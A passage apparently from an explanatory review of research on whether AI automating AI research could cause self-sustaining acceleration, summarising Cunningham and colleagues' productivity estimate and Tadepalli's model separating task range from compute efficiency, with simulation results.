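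Cunningham and colleagues calculate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate, from companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the fourfold gain required. They call this a rough calculation, and because they find that the effect has been growing, they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

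Tadepalli (2026) published a more detailed model in October in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He objects that the usual equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher, which implies that some number of first-year students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models. His model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power.

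Progress accelerates only if AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both improve fast enough. If AI became more efficient but could not do any new tasks, the work left to people would limit progress. If it could do more tasks without becoming more efficient, companies would have to spread the same computing power across more work. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of improvement, and both returns must be above 1.

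| Source of progress | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do more research tasks | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| AI does more work per unit of computing power | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. The biggest uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving, because published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

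Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, so his result does not answer Epoch AI's objection. His model also has no upper limit. Once both returns are above 1, they stay there and progress accelerates forever. The 49% is therefore an estimate of whether recent trends could start an explosion, not of how far one would go.

His result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues because they ask whether the feedback is strong enough now, while he asks whether it would eventually become strong enough if recent trends continued. They also point out that AI software could become more efficient at an accelerating rate without its capabilities also accelerating, for example if those capabilities were close to a hard ceiling. AI might also improve rapidly at the narrow skills needed to make software more efficient without getting much better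 at other valuable work.
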